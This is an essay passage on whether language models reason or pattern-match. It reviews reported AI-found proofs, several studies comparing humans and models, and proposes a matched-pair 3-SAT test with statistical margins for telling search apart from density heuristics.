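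*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its users told it not to give up. The conjecture says that in any network where removing a single link never disconnects two parts, a set of closed loops can cover every link exactly twice. In November, OpenAI's AI-generated results included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimization.

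Like a witness, a checked proof is correct regardless of how the model found it. The models also couldn't have copied complete solutions to these problems from their training data, since nobody had published any. The proofs are therefore strong evidence, independent of any puzzle, that these systems can build long chains of valid deductions. This makes it very hard to argue from 2024 or 2025 accuracy curves that language models in general cannot reason.

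The 2026 results are much weaker evidence of how the same models would do on a 75-variable formula without tools. A mathematician can often replace a long search with a good idea, but a random formula usually has no structure that would allow this, so anyone solving it by hand has to keep track of hundreds of small steps. One of the 2026 results is an algorithm for 3-SAT, but a system that can discover such an algorithm could still make mistakes when carrying out a search by hand, as a computer scientist might.

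The proofs also don't give a success rate, because OpenAI calls its ten results a selection. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős set. The proofs don't show how earlier models worked either, so they leave open whether R1 searched in early 2025.

### Does search count as reasoning?

Under Bottou's definition it does, because a search combines known operations into a new chain.

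Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit how language models work. He treats a model as a function from the preceding text to probabilities for the next token. On this view, text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities and isn't guaranteed to be logically consistent. An accuracy curve can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what happens inside the model. But the hand-built network of Pan and colleagues also maps preceding text to the next token, and it carries out a logical search without error, so being such a function doesn't rule out following a logical procedure. Whether trained models do so is an empirical question.

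Others think it is a mistake to contrast reasoning with pattern matching at all. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday questions to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People often failed to say that the soup gets colder, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71% across all the questions, and models tended to make similar errors. Altering activity inside the models showed that this similarity depended most on the parts that responded to specific content. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

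This is a good reply to anyone who treats a content-sensitive error as proof that a model doesn't reason, but it is less relevant to long formulas. A model can use a familiar association to answer a question about soup, but not to find 50 values that satisfy 210 clauses. The stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 90% and 87%, also matched the human pattern of answers less closely.

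*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) proposes a spectrum based on how much of the preceding text each new token depends on. If a model regularly writes down its current state, the next step needs only the last few lines. When a model solves an equation, the state is the current form of the equation. In 3-SAT, it would be the values set so far and the formula in the prompt.

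Researchers trained a small model to solve equations, with different versions writing the state more or less often. Writing it often gave higher accuracy from fewer examples, while versions that never wrote it did no better than a model that answered without any steps. But writing the state often also made the model more fragile. When the researchers inserted random operations into the working 20% of the time, the version that wrote the state after every step solved 333 problems, and the version that never wrote it solved 473.

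The spectrum is useful because researchers can measure a model's place on it. Nadgir and colleagues limited two Qwen3 models to the prompt and a short stretch of recent text, less than 15% as long as the full trace. The models kept over 75% of their accuracy on three standard benchmarks. A similar test on constraint problems could show how much of a trace a model uses.

"Reasoner" and "pattern matcher" are probably poor labels for a whole model. A test can still show whether a model searched for solutions to a particular set of formulas or inferred its answers from their density, because the two methods produce different results.

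### A test that could tell the methods apart

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model searches for solutions to 3-SAT formulas. She gives every formula 50 variables and 210 clauses, which fixes the density at 4.2 and keeps prompt length nearly constant. She generates a large pool of formulas, takes the unsatisfiable ones, and looks for a single sign change that makes each one satisfiable, which gives her matched pairs. At this density a sizeable minority of formulas should be unsatisfiable, so she doesn't have to rely on the very rare cases that Zhang and colleagues needed at lower densities.

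Next she separates the amount of search from everything else. She runs a solver several times on each formula and averages the number of conflicts. She keeps 60 pairs in which both formulas cause about 20 conflicts and another 60 pairs in which both cause about 60 conflicts. Franco and colleagues similarly chose formulas near the transition with solver effort above and below the median.

A pair counts as correct only if the model gives a valid witness for the satisfiable formula and calls the other unsatisfiable. She also makes a second version of every pair, shuffling the clauses and renaming the variables with scattered four-digit numbers. Swapping the numbers 1 to 50 among the variables would be a weak test, because a shuffled random formula looks like any other random formula. With both versions, there are 480 prompts.

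She allows up to 64,000 tokens per answer and no code, and reports both limits with the results. A run with Python would be a separate experiment. She first does a short trial run to check that fewer than 5% of answers reach the token limit. If some still do in the main test, she reports one score that counts them as failures and another that leaves them out.

Before testing the model, she publishes dated predictions. For the search row, she assumes a 1% risk at each conflict of an error that ruins the answer, so the chance of getting both formulas right is 0.99⁴⁰ for the easier pairs and 0.99¹²⁰ for the harder ones.

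| Method | Pairs with few conflicts | Pairs with many conflicts | Effect of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 67% | 30% | little |
| Search tied to the usual notation | 67% | 30% | large drop |
| Reading density or length | 0% | 0% | none |
| Tallying signs | close to 0% | close to 0% | none |

The number of pairs determines how small a difference she can detect. For an accuracy of 50% on 60 independent instances, the usual 95% margin of error is

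$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.127.$$

Verma also used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more accurate and gives 38% to 62%, or about ±12 points. The margin for a difference between two groups is wider.

| Instances per group | Margin on one score near 50% | Margin on a difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points | ±28 points |
| 60 | ±12 points | ±18 points |
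| 240 | ±6 points | ±9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

Shojaee and colleagues had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, so they could detect a collapse but not a modest decline. The predicted gap here is 37 points, and 60 pairs per group should easily be enough to detect it. The relabelled versions don't add to the sample size, because they repeat the same underlying problems.

If the model scores near 67% and 30%, and relabelling makes little difference, the result supports the conclusion that the model searches, but not that it can prove a formula unsatisfiable.

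A very reliable model with a 0.1% risk per conflict might score 96% and 89%. The tester would need about 200 pairs per group to have a good chance of detecting that slope, but the witnesses alone would rule out guessing.

Scores near zero in both groups wouldn't show whether the model searches. A model that searches but has a 10% risk of error at each conflict would get only about one of the 60 easier pairs right and none of the harder ones. The tester would have to repeat the test with smaller formulas of perhaps 20 variables before concluding that the model doesn't search.
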